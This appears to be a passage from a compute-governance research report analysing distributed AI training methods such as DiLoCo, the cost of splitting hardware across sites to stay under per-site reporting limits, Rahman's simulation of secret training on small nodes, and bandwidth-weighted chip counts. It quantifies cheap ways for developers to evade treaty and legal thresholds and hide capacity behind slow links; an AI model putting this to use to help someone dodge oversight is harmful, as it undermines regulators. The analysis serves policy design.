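DiLoCo performs worse with more nodes and better with larger models. With two nodes, it overtook ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues also found that larger models tolerate longer gaps between exchanges. These trends favour training a frontier model across a few sites.

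A small difference in loss can mean a large difference in computing. According to the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to their ordinary runs, a loss 1.1% higher means that ordinary training could have produced an equally good model with about a fifth less computing. The 0.3% gap for four nodes corresponds to about 6% less computing.

The trend for four nodes is also weaker than the fitted curves imply. On those curves, four nodes would overtake ordinary training at roughly 4 billion parameters, but in the actual runs the gap stayed at about 0.3% from 2.4 billion to 10 billion. One possible reason is that Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for the two largest models from smaller ones instead of tuning them separately. These results do not show that the penalty disappears as models grow when there are more than two nodes.

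Douillard, Rush and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Acker and colleagues in which a version of DiLoCo produced a worse model than ordinary training did, and further training did not make up the difference. In Douillard, Rush and colleagues' own tests, the decoupled model did about as well as the ordinary one after further training, though individual scores varied widely. The decoupled model scored 35.4% in mathematics, compared with 23.8% for the ordinary model, but 18.6% on a hard knowledge test, compared with 21.4%.

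The evidence is thinnest for training across many small nodes. Rahman based his estimates of lost efficiency on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 nodes, but some of his scenarios have up to 250 times as many nodes. Covenant-72B extends the evidence to a larger model but not to many more nodes, since it never combined more than 20 updates at once. A developer with four or eight large sites can therefore rely on published results much more than one with thousands of small nodes, who would also face the extra costs of using them.

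### Reinforcement learning and serving users

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers now also spend much of their computing power on reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces what led to good scores. Generating the attempts can take most of the computation, and nodes can do it without communicating with one another.

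A node that generates attempts sends back text, which is far smaller than a gradient. Covenant-72B's vocabulary has 262,208 tokens, so 19 bits are enough to identify each one, and a million tokens take up about 2.4 MB. The node also periodically needs a new copy of the model. At 16 bits per parameter, a copy of a 72-billion-parameter model is 144 GB, which takes about an hour to download at the average US home speed. Compression can shorten the download, and the node can keep generating attempts with a slightly outdated copy while it waits.

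Serving users requires even less communication between sites than training does. Once a site has a copy of the model, it only needs to receive questions and send back answers, without contacting other sites. A company could run a model at 1,000 sites with no fast links between them, so the speed of those links can't be used to estimate how many users it could serve.

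## What does it cost to stay under a per-site limit by splitting sites?

A few large sites can train one model together and lose little speed, so a company could stay under a per-site limit by building two datacenters instead of one. The cost depends mainly on how low the limit is. At the scale of the 2023 executive order, splitting one datacenter into two adds less than 1% to the cost of chips and buildings. Under the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty, the best available estimate implies that a developer pays about 1.6 times the price of an ordinary cluster for a run of 10^24 operations, and about 38 times for a run of 10^26.

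### Two datacenters just under the order's limit

Suppose a company wants 200,000 H100s and splits them equally between two datacenters. Counted in 16-bit operations, each datacenter performs 9.9 × 10^19 per second, just under the order's threshold of 10^20, so the company doesn't have to report either one. Rahman uses prices and mark-ups that put an H100 at about $25,000 by itself and about $50,000 installed in a working cluster, so the 200,000 installed chips cost about $10 billion. The buildings add roughly $2 billion at the $9 million per megawatt that Epoch AI assumed for its 23-site design.

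The company also has to connect the sites. The table shows the cost of a 1,000 km link with ten fibre pairs, based on Epoch AI's unit prices.

| Item | Unit price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laying the cable underground | $53,300 per km | $53.3 million |
| Ten fibre pairs | $57 per km for each pair | $0.6 million |
| 40 switches | $21,600 each | $0.9 million |
| Amplifiers along the route | up to $1,000 per km | up to $1 million |

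The total is about $56 million, or less than 0.5% of the $12 billion project. The link carries 512,000 Gbit/s in each direction, enough to send the 810-gigabyte gradient of Llama 3.1 in 13 milliseconds, and the signal's round trip adds another 10 milliseconds. If each training step covers 16 million tokens, 200,000 H100s complete it in about half a second, so the exchange adds less than 5% to the time per step even if the chips sit idle during it.

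A real link would probably cost more. Epoch AI's price list has no separate line for the optical modules at the ends of each channel, and Microsoft's fibre deals, which Transformer reports at over $10 billion, suggest that companies spend heavily on such networks. But even at ten times the price, the link would be only about 5% of the project's cost. The choice of city can affect the cost more. Epoch AI cites construction costs of $9.3 million per megawatt of computing load in San Antonio and $15 million in Reno, a difference of $570 million for 100 megawatts.

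The order also set no minimum distance between datacenters. If the second one is 15 km away, the cable and switches cost less than $2 million. Splitting brings other expenses that nobody has priced, such as a second set of permits and a second maintenance team.

In return, the company avoids some paperwork. The Chamber of Commerce calculated that this would take each company 333 hours a year, which would cost about $67,000 at $200 an hour. Avoiding even ten times as much paperwork would not justify a $56 million cable, and the company would still have to report its largest models. Keeping the site secret would be a better reason to split it than avoiding the cost of filing.

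### Has any company done it?

There is no public sign that a company split a site to avoid reporting. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) described the industry's plans in September 2024, when the order was in force. It attributed the move to several sites to construction times, permits, regulations and power supply. "Regulations" could include the reporting rule, but the word appears in a list of constraints on building at one site, so it more likely refers to planning and environmental rules.

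The sites were also too big for splitting to help. Patel and colleagues put one of Google's training campuses at close to 300 megawatts and expected it to reach 500 the following year, while a hall of H100s needs only about 100 megawatts to reach the order's limit. Sites have grown since. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta can do 3 × 10^20 useful operations per second at 30% of its rated 8-bit speed. Its rated speed is therefore about 10^21, ten times the limit, so Microsoft would have had to divide it into at least 11 sites to avoid reporting any of them.

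Developers pay attention to thresholds when crossing one requires more than filling out a form. In Wales, the developer Curtis Hall proposed a temporary 49.9-megawatt gas plant for a datacenter campus. DCD's *Curtis Hall proposes temporary 49.9MW gas power plant for Cardiff data center* notes that this is just under the size that needs approval from the Welsh government. The plant's size alone doesn't prove that the company chose it to avoid that approval, and the company did not split anything.

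Florida's SB 484 sets special rules for datacenters with a peak load of 50 megawatts or more at a single location. The legislature evidently expected splitting, since an owner may not divide the load at one location into several smaller connections to stay below the threshold, according to Compute Law Blog. But three sites of 45 megawatts each remain outside the rules. FSU Law's *The 50-Megawatt Threshold* advises developers and their lawyers that such distinctions may matter when they structure a project. Like the executive order, the law doesn't add separate sites together, and several sites may cost an owner little more than a single large one.

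### Rahman's simulation of very small sites

A treaty that bans large training runs would give developers a much stronger reason to split their hardware, and its limit could be thousands of times lower. Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated this case in May 2026. In the simulation, a developer wants to train a prohibited model and keeps every node at or below 16 H100-equivalents, with 100 Mbit/s connections and a 100-millisecond delay between nodes. Rahman modelled only pretraining because later stages of training need less communication.

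The developer has 740 days. Rahman took this limit from a model by Epoch AI, which starts from the observation that a very long run is a mistake when technology is improving. A competitor who starts later, with better chips and methods and a bigger budget, can finish first. The longest sensible run is

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware, software and investment, expressed as natural logarithms. At recent rates (growth of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 times per year) the formula gives 4.5 months. Rahman assumed that a treaty would slow growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, so that

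T = 1 ÷ (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) = 2.03 years, or 740 days.

### How the simulator counts useful operations

Nodes that work apart waste some of their effort. Rahman measures a run by the number of operations that a single central cluster would have needed for the same progress:

useful operations = raw operations × η.

The efficiency factor η lies between 0 and 1 and is the product of several smaller factors:

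- **Rare exchange:** with H steps between exchanges, the factor is 1 − α × log10(H), and α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so exchanging every 50 steps leaves 91% of the value.
- **Compression:** shrinking the updates 150-fold leaves 99%, a figure that Rahman based on Covenant-72B.
- **Averaging many copies:** each copy learns from different data and may find a different solution, and the average of two good solutions can be worse than either. This factor ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and causes most of the loss in most of the runs.
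- **Splitting the model:** if several nodes share one copy, they must compress the intermediate results that they pass to each other. When every node holds a whole copy, this factor is 1.

A second penalty, χ, applies to models that are too small for the amount of training they receive. For any number of operations, there is a best balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, called "Chinchilla-optimal" after a DeepMind model. Each node holds a copy of the model, so the node's memory limits the model's size. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total, enough to train a model of about 91 billion parameters at 14 bytes per parameter. A developer with many small nodes therefore has to train a small model for too long. Multiplying the useful operations by χ gives the quality-adjusted total, which is the number of operations a central cluster would need to train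 an equally good model of the best size.

Rahman's cheapest way to reach 10^25 uses 34 nodes of 16 GH200s, an Nvidia chip with the H100's speed and more memory. Each node can do 3.17 × 10^16 8-bit operations per second. The results imply that chips run at 40% of their rated speed, so over 740 days, or 63.9 million seconds, the calculation is

34 × 3.17 × 10^16 × 0.4 × 63.9 million = 2.8 × 10^25 raw operations,

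2.8 × 10^25 × 0.37 = 1.0 × 10^25 useful operations,

1.0 × 10^25 × 0.625 = 6.4 × 10^24 after the adjustment for quality.

### What each run costs

The table gives the cheapest hardware Rahman found for each target. The last column compares its cost with that of a single H100 cluster that reaches the same target in 740 days, assuming the same installed price per chip and 40% of rated speed.

| Target in useful operations | Nodes | Hardware cost | η | χ | Quality-adjusted operations | Cost relative to one cluster |
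|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 times |
| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | $6.3 million | 0.60 | 0.96 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.9 times |
| 10^25 | 34 | $30.7 million | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 3.1 times |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | $91.3 million | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 4.4 times |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1) | 625 | $441 million | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 12 times |
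| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | 2,880 | $2.32 billion | 0.42 | 0.29 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 35 times |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.80 billion | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 38 times |

The cheapest rows of the table should worry a regulator most. Two nodes are enough to break the draft treaty's ban on runs above 10^24 operations, and seven can perform as many operations as it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Those seven could not train DeepSeek-V3 itself, because it has 671 billion parameters and Rahman's nodes for that row hold 160 billion.

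At the expensive end, going from 625 nodes to 4,706 multiplies the cost by 8.6 but the quality-adjusted total by less than two. Because the model is small, the run of 10^26 useful operations is equivalent in model quality to only 2.1 × 10^25 operations of well-balanced central training. A single cluster of about 415 H100s could do that central training in the same 740 days for $21 million, about 1/180 of what the developer paid.

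The rise in η in the last two rows is misleading. In those runs, two nodes share each copy of the model, so a copy on H100s can have 180 billion parameters. Each pair exchanges results with the other pairs every 3 steps instead of 19, which probably explains the smaller loss from averaging. But the two halves of each copy must constantly pass data over a 100 Mbit/s connection. The 4,706 nodes contain 75,296 H100s, which at 40% of rated speed would do 3.8 × 10^27 raw operations in 740 days. Rahman's figures imply only 2.5 × 10^26, so the chips run at less than 3% of their rated speed and presumably spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

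The quality adjustment is too harsh for the middle of the table, as Rahman acknowledges. Developers often train a small model for longer than the optimum because it is cheaper to run afterwards. Epoch AI notes that recent open models were trained on up to 480 tokens per active parameter. The 34-node run uses about 180, well within normal practice, while the run of 10^26 uses about 1,300.

Rahman concludes that a developer could evade the draft treaty for $1.6 million, the EU AI Act for $31 million and California's SB 53 for $3.8 billion. The EU law requires safety evaluations for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and SB 53, a transparency law from 2025, applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26. But both laws count all the operations in a run, including those that distributed training wastes. By that count, the 625-node run, which costs $441 million, uses 2.5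 × 10^26 operations and exceeds SB 53's threshold. Neither law depends on the size of a cluster, so a developer who splits its hardware still has to comply, although splitting makes it harder for the authorities to notice if it doesn't.

### The penalty for many copies

The simulator's penalties for infrequent exchange and for averaging come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, so Rahman had to extrapolate to thousands of copies. Much of the evidence comes from Charles and colleagues, who tested up to eight copies. Epoch AI interprets their results as a 1.5-fold loss of training compute between one copy and eight, and extends this to a sixfold loss at 10,000 copies. If the loss keeps growing by the same factor for every eightfold increase in copies, 34 copies retain 50% of their value and 625 retain 28%. Rahman's simulator gives lower figures, 37% and 15%. Both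 estimates start from the same experiments, so they could be wrong in the same way.

Rahman treats Covenant-72B as a successful test of the simulator because the model matched Llama-2-70B after training on much less text. This is weak evidence because Covenant-72B came out almost three years after Llama-2-70B, and better data could have hidden a large loss from averaging.

The results in the lower rows would hold even if the efficiency estimate were much too high. If efficiency were half of what Rahman estimates, the seven-node hardware, at $6.3 million, would still pass 10^24 useful operations, and the 101-node hardware, at $91 million, would still pass 10^25. A well-funded company could afford either, so a limit of 16 H100s per site does not by itself keep a developer below 10^25.

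The figures for 10^26 are much less certain. They depend on using thousands of copies of the model, and on nodes sharing a copy over the internet. Rahman calculates that with eight nodes to a copy and pessimistic assumptions about compression, the quality-adjusted total for 2,000 nodes would fall by 49%. The formula for the best model size is another source of uncertainty, because researchers fitted it to runs of at most 6 × 10^23 operations. The resulting error could go in either direction. The $3.8 billion is best read as a sign that costs rise steeply above 10^25.

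### Enough text to train on

Rahman assumes that the developer never runs out of good training text. A common rule of thumb puts the operations in a training run at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the largest run in the table, this gives

2.5 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 180 billion) = 235 trillion tokens.

Rahman mentions "tens of trillions" of tokens at the upper end, but the simulation's results imply several times more. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model for which Epoch AI knew the training details in 2025, used just over 30 trillion. A developer with a dataset of that size would have to train on it almost eight times, and a model learns less from each repetition. The quality-adjusted 2.1 × 10^25 is therefore probably too high.

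The two-node run needs 3 trillion tokens and the 34-node run needs about 29 trillion. Large companies have already collected at least that much, but it is a lot for a secret project. Data is therefore a serious obstacle only to the runs that were already too expensive to make much sense.

### Less than two years

The time limit matters more than Rahman suggests. Rahman writes that in six months the simulated hardware would still exceed the relevant thresholds "by wide margins". But each row gives the cheapest hardware that reaches its target in 740 days, and in six months the same nodes would do only a quarter of the work. Even the 625 nodes would fall just short of 10^25 useful operations. A developer with only six months would therefore have to spend more than $441 million to reach 10^25, which costs $30.7 million over two years. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 remains cheap to break,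 since the 34 nodes would do 2.5 × 10^24 in six months.

This also makes the $31 million figure for the EU AI Act less realistic. The act applies today, without a treaty slowing competitors, and at recent growth rates the longest sensible run is 4.5 months. To complete 10^25 useful operations in that time, a developer would need hardware costing between $441 million and $2.3 billion. It could take two years with cheaper hardware, but by then its model would be far behind its competitors'.

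### Running costs and the risk of discovery

The hardware prices leave out electricity, premises and staff. Electricity is a minor cost, about $1 million for the 34-node run at 1.1 kilowatts per chip and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff are a bigger problem for the developer, who needs people to buy, install and repair the machines at every site. Rahman points out that each of these workers could report the operation.

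MIRI made the same argument in April 2026, when it wrote of technicians visiting tens of thousands of nodes. Rahman's largest run has 4,706 nodes, and the runs cheap enough to be tempting have a few dozen at most. Suppose, for illustration, that each node has a 1% chance per year of being discovered, independently of the others. The chance that no node is discovered in 740 days is then 96% for a network of two nodes, 50% for 34, 13% for 101 and practically zero for 625. The true rate could be much higher or lower, and finding one node would not necessarily expose the rest. But with any steady risk per site, discovery threatens large runs far more than small ones.

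The developer also needs chips that the authorities have not traced. Barnett argues that poor hardware tracking makes distributed training more dangerous because it leaves more untracked chips to train on. About a million frontier chips have no identified owner. The 34-node run needs 544 chips, and the 10^26 run needs about 75,000, or one in 13 of that total.

### Will anyone try it?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which many people contribute hardware and nobody is in charge. People often confuse the two in policy debates. The costs Rahman describes apply to distributed training, where a single developer pays for every chip. The organisers of a decentralised project may own hardly any of the hardware, so the cost of splitting it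 matters little to them. Their difficulty is finding enough contributors.

Kryś and colleagues think that new training methods have made it much easier to split a run to avoid oversight, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it or whether low-communication training can keep up with the frontier. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because the new methods change how developers use chips without reducing the number they need. In Rahman's results, splitting increases that number, from about 2,000 H100s in one cluster to about 75,000 in small nodes for the 10^26 run.

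*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the doubt about the frontier but treats the trend as the greater concern. It warns that if distributed training continues to scale, governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade.

Money is one constraint on decentralised projects. Kryś and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that the leading decentralised startups had raised about $145 million in total. That would pay for the hardware in Rahman's 101-node run, but only a third of the hardware in the 625-node run.

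Kryś and colleagues also asked for an estimate of how much hardware such projects could pool, and Epoch AI made a rough one in December 2025. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. A network of that speed could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, although Kryś and colleagues caution that speed on protein simulations does not translate directly into AI training. Epoch AI found that decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. But Epoch AI expects the rapid growth to last only three to six years, and doubts that decentralised projects will reach the frontier this decade.

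## Would weighting chips by bandwidth count them better?

Splitting a cluster reduces its performance only slightly when fast fibre joins a few large sites, but greatly when thousands of small nodes depend on home broadband. Neither per-site nor aggregate limits account for this difference. A regulator could instead add up an owner's chips across all sites, giving less weight to chips at sites with slower links to the rest.

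### The formula

The weighted total W is a sum over the owner's sites:

W = C1 × w(b1) + C2 × w(b2) + …

C is a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, and b is its bandwidth to the owner's other sites. The weight w rises from 0 for a site with no connection to 1 for a site with links so fast that distance does not reduce performance. The owner must report if W is above the limit.

The formula must give the largest site a weight of 1, whatever its links. Otherwise, a company with a single hall would have a b of zero, because it has no other sites, and the hall would not count. The old Composite Theoretical Performance formula likewise counted the fastest processor in full.

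No published proposal appears to use such a sum as a reporting threshold, so the weights and examples here are new calculations from published figures. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest equivalent, a unit for trading computing power. The unit scores hardware on several measures, with an H100 as the current baseline, and corrects for the links between chips. It is meant for scheduling and pricing work in a market where sellers want a high score, whereas an owner under a reporting rule wants a low one.

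Other writers have suggested limiting the links between chips, which would change what the hardware can do, whereas a weighted total only changes how a regulator counts it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on the total bandwidth between them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers letting an approved group of chips communicate freely while restricting its links to the outside, and leaves the right speed limit to further research.

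### The case for a sliding scale

Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, two halls with 60,000 H100s each could count as a single reportable cluster if the link between them ran at 301 Gbit/s, but neither might have to be reported if it ran at 299 Gbit/s. The owner could avoid reporting by slowing the link slightly, with no noticeable loss of training speed. If chips were weighted by bandwidth on a sliding scale, such a small change would barely affect the count.

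An owner could still lower W by slowing the links. The main advantage of weighting is that the owner would then lose as much training power as it removes from the count, but only if the weights are accurate. Suppose the limit is 1,000 and an owner has 1,500 H100s in small nodes. To get under the limit, it would have to slow the links until the network trained no faster than 1,000 H100s in one hall.

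Weighting also spares some owners who have many chips but little ability to train a large model. A hospital group with 11 H100s in each of 100 clinics has a plain total of 1,100. If a 100 Mbit/s connection has a weight of 0.33, its weighted total is

11 + (1,089 × 0.33) = 370.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls for definitions that make this kind of distinction, covering the hardware of concern while leaving out most computing unrelated to industrial-scale AI. It also lists as an open question how efficiently many small clusters can train a model, which would have to be known to set the bandwidth weights.

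Finally, W could help inspectors decide where to go first. One owner might have 4,000 H100s at eight sites joined at 1 Gbit/s, and another might have 6,000 in nodes of 16 on 30 Mbit/s connections. Inspectors going by the unweighted chip count would start with the second owner. Going by W, they would start with the first, which has a W of 3,300 under the weights derived below, compared with 555 for the second.

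### Weights from the cost of slow links

Rahman estimated the cheapest hardware for a run of 10^25 useful operations at several connection speeds. As in the rest of that simulation, the developer has 740 days and keeps every node at or below 16 H100-equivalents. At 100 Mbit/s the hardware costs $30.7 million, which Rahman puts at about three times the cost of centralised training. A central cluster would therefore cost about $10.2 million, and dividing that by the cost at each speed gives a weight. At 300 Mbit/s, for example,

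10.2 ÷ 18.6 = 0.55.

| Connection between nodes | Cheapest hardware for 10^25 | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central cluster | about 200 H100s | $10.2 million | 1 |
| 1 Gbit/s | 256 H100s | $12.9 million | 0.8 |
| 300 Mbit/s | 368 H100s | $18.6 million | 0.55 |
| 100 Mbit/s | 544 GH200s | $30.7 million | 0.33 |
| Chinese average (207 Mbit/s down, 47 up) | 608 GH200s | $34.3 million | 0.30 |
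| 30 Mbit/s | 8,400 A100s | $119 million | 0.09 |
| 10 Mbit/s | 49,312 GH200s | $2.79 billion | 0.004 |

Faster links help mainly because the nodes can combine their results more often, which gives their copies of the model less time to diverge. They do this every 61 steps at 30 Mbit/s, every 19 at 100 Mbit/s and every 2 at 1 Gbit/s.

Counting H100-equivalents instead of dollars gives similar weights of about 0.78 at 1 Gbit/s, 0.37 at 100 Mbit/s, and 0.004 at 10 Mbit/s. Differences in chip prices therefore do not explain the shape of the curve.

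Nearly all of the change happens below 1 Gbit/s. The speed limits in the legal definitions are 25, 100 and 300 Gbit/s, so even the lowest is 25 times as fast as a link that already has a weight of 0.8. A regulator who gave full weight at 25 Gbit/s and reduced it in proportion to speed would set the weight at 1 Gbit/s to

1 ÷ 25 = 0.04,

a twentieth of what Rahman's costs imply. If full weight began at 300 Gbit/s, the same link would have a weight of about 0.003. A sliding scale based on the existing legal limits would therefore miss most of the training power of sites with ordinary business connections.

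### How reliable the weights are

The table covers only one target and very small nodes. The same connection has a very different weight at other targets. At 100 Mbit/s, Rahman's costs imply a weight of 0.63 with two nodes, 0.08 with 625 and 0.03 with 4,706.

If the formula took the number of sites into account, an owner could manipulate that number. A company with ten large sites could put one chip in each of 500 offices, bring its count to 510, and claim the lower weight for every site. The regulator would then have to decide which sites really take part in training.

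The weight more than triples between the 30 Mbit/s row and the Chinese average, although the upload speed is only about 50% higher. So the curve has its own steep stretch, where a modest change in an internet contract could decide whether someone has to report. Part of the jump comes from Rahman's simulator switching from A100s to GH200s between the two rows.

The 10 Mbit/s figure is the least reliable. In that row, pairs of nodes share each copy of the model over the slow connection, and the chips do only about 1% of the work they could do without waiting for data. Rahman writes elsewhere in the paper that low-communication training remains workable at lower speeds if nodes compress data more and exchange it less often. A developer might therefore find an arrangement much cheaper than the $2.79 billion one, in which case the true weight would be higher than 0.004.

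Most of the weights fall if they are meant to reflect how good a model the owner could train. In the 1 Gbit/s row, each node holds a 91-billion-parameter model and trains it for far longer than is efficient. Rahman's adjustment for this reduces the run's value to 5.7 × 10^24 operations and the weight from 0.8 to roughly 0.45. But this happens because a small node has limited memory, so a large site with the same connection would not have the problem.

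Simulations in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* show that bandwidth affects large sites differently. They estimate the network speeds needed to keep chips busy while eight datacenters train a 5-billion-parameter model. The table applies those estimates to a 1 Gbit/s link. The figure for ordinary training is an extrapolation.

| Method | Computing time per step | Share of time spent computing at 1 Gbit/s |
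|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 second | about 1% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit updates | 1 second | 50% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit updates | 5 seconds | over 99% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit updates | 1 second | over 99% |

The right weight for the same link could therefore be 0.01, 0.5 or almost 1 (before any loss from averaging the copies). Longer steps help because the nodes have more time to send each update.

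Training a bigger model involves sending more data. The 405-billion-parameter model that Charles and colleagues simulated needed 34 Gbit/s with an exchange every 100 steps. But *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* estimates that an even larger model, the size of DeepSeek-V3, could keep its chips almost fully busy with 4 Gbit/s, compared with about 1,000 Gbit/s for ordinary training. A regulator who wanted one curve for everyone would have to choose a model size and a training method, and most owners would use a different combination.

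### 6,000 chips under a limit of 1,000

Suppose that an owner has 6,000 H100-equivalents and must report if the count is above 1,000. It can put them in one hall, at ten sites of 600, or in 375 nodes of 16. Fast fibre joins the ten sites, so they have a weight of about 1. Epoch AI's 23-site design supports that figure, since the exchanges between its sites add less than 5% to each training step. The small nodes use ordinary internet connections. At 100 Mbit/s, their weighted total is

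16 + (374 × 16 × 0.33) = 1,991.

| Arrangement | Per-site count | Plain total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hall of 6,000 | 6,000: report | 6,000: report | 6,000: report |
| Ten sites of 600, fast fibre | 600: no report | 6,000: report | 6,000: report |
| 375 nodes of 16, 100 Mbit/s | 16: no report | 6,000: report | 1,991: report |
| 375 nodes of 16, 30 Mbit/s | 16: no report | 6,000: report | 555: no report |

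The weighted total improves on the per-site count, which misses every arrangement except the single hall. But the plain total catches everything the weighted total catches, and also the nodes on 30 Mbit/s connections. No weight is above 1, so W can never be higher than the plain total. If both use the same limit, weighting can therefore only exempt owners whom the plain total would cover.

Exempting the nodes in the last row from reporting is defensible if the weights are right, because a hall with 555 H100s would not have to report either. Such a hall could still perform 10^25 operations in about nine months, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of rated speed. If that is too dangerous to leave unreported, the limit of 1,000 is too high, with or without weights.

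The result for 100 Mbit/s is uncertain because its weight of 0.33 comes from a run with 34 nodes, and this owner has 375. Rahman's results for 101 and 625 nodes suggest a weight closer to 0.1, which would reduce W to about 600. The owner would then not have to report, so the uncertainty in the weights is large enough to reverse the decision in a case the scheme is meant to decide.

The choice of curve matters for the ten sites too. If they used 1 Gbit/s connections instead of fibre, W would be 600 + (5,400 × 0.8) = 4,920. With the proportional scale that reaches full weight at 25 Gbit/s, W would be 816, so an owner with 6,000 chips would avoid reporting by choosing an ordinary business connection.

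### Owners could use slow links to hide capacity

A discount for slow links gives owners a reason to split their chips. With a limit of 1,000, an owner can hold about 3,000 H100-equivalents in nodes of 16 on 100 Mbit/s connections before it has to report. At 30 Mbit/s it can hold almost 11,000. At 10 Mbit/s the number is

16 + (984 ÷ 0.004) = 246,016,

more than a fifth of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, the largest known site.

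Connections are much easier to change than chips. This weakens the reply a supporter of weighting could make, that these chips are of little use for training while their connections remain slow. If the owner with 246,016 H100-equivalents upgraded every node to 1 Gbit/s, W would rise from 1,000 to about 197,000 without the owner buying any chips. Rahman points out that the cost of a better internet connection is negligible next to the hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of hardware in each node, and that there are too many broadband customers to audit them all.

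The plain total counts chips whatever the speed of their links, so the regulator would already know about them before the owner upgraded the network. Under weighting, the regulator might first learn of them when the owner was ready to train. A duty to report planned upgrades would help with honest owners, but an owner who meant to train in secret would not file the report.

The discount for low bandwidth would be safer if the owner could not raise the bandwidth later. Some proposals would build a communication limit into the chips or seal a group of chips inside equipment that enforces one. A regulator could then grant a low weight only to sites with such a limit. However, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that someone would have to verify that both the physical and software limits were working. The regulator would therefore need to inspect the sites that the discount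 was meant to let it ignore.

### Training methods change faster than rules

Li and colleagues' correction for links helps show why no weight stays correct for long. It compares the number of operations a group of chips can do in the time it takes to send one byte with the number the job requires for each byte sent. If the job requires fewer operations than the chips can do in that time, the chips have to wait.

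For a node of 16 H100s on a 100 Mbit/s connection, the hardware ratio at 16 bits is

1.58 × 10^16 ÷ 12.5 million = 1.3 billion operations per byte.

At six operations per parameter for each token and two bytes per parameter in the gradient, a node that processes 100,000 tokens per step in ordinary training does

6 × 100,000 ÷ 2 = 300,000 operations per byte,

about 4,000 times too few to keep the chips busy. An exchange every 100 steps raises the ratio to 30 million. With the 73-fold compression that Covenant-72B's method achieves compared with 16-bit numbers, it reaches 2.2 billion, which is enough. The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. The chips and the cable are the same throughout, and only the method has changed. (The calculation covers sending only, and it ignores the efficiency lost through rare exchanges.)

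*Streaming DiLoCo* lists the network speed needed to keep chips computing 99% of the time in simulated training of a 100-billion-parameter model. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025), published only a month later, reduces that speed further by letting nodes train for longer while their updates are in transit.

| Method | Speed needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 471.5 Gbit/s |
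| Original DiLoCo | 184.2 Gbit/s |
| Streaming DiLoCo, sending the model in fragments | 19.3 Gbit/s |
| The same, training during the transfer | 5.2 Gbit/s |
| The same, with 4-bit updates | 1.4 Gbit/s |
| Eager updates | 0.4 Gbit/s |

If the 2023 executive order had set bandwidth weights based on ordinary training, a 5 Gbit/s link would have had a weight of at most 0.03 for this model. Sixteen months later, a link a tenth as fast was enough to keep the chips busy. These results come from simulations of waiting time that leave out any loss of model quality, but an error that large would make the weighted total useless.

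A later paper, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, estimates that eight nodes with 200 Mbit/s connections would need 29 weeks to train on a trillion tokens with DiLoCo and 16 weeks with a newer method. That software change alone would require raising the weight for 200 Mbit/s connections by about 80%. But the new method can be slower than DiLoCo on very slow links.

The penalty for using many nodes may shrink as well. *SPICE* (2026) introduces a method in which each node sends fewer values to more of the other nodes. When bandwidth is tight, this produces a better model than sending more values to fewer nodes, and it limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

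A regulator could revise the weights every year, but published research only shows what developers have chosen to reveal. If a developer had a better method, W would underestimate its real ability to train, which would give it a good reason to keep the method secret. Setting the weights higher than current research suggests would provide a margin of safety. But as methods improve and the weights approach 1, the weighted total approaches the plain total.

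### Which bandwidth to measure

The bandwidth b could mean the speed the equipment can reach, the speed the owner pays for, or the amount of data actually transferred. An owner with a 100 Gbit/s cable may have it switched off or use it only for occasional backups.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured how much traffic can vary on one link. They connected two servers, each with two A100s, at 100 Gbit/s. Ordinary training sent an average of 1 to 3 gigabytes per second (8 to 24 Gbit/s) between them, while answering users' requests sent about 10 kilobytes per second. A DiLoCo run that exchanged results every 500 steps sent almost nothing most of the time, with bursts of 1.2 to 1.6 Gbit/s. It moved about 100 gigabytes in total, compared with over 10 terabytes for ordinary training.

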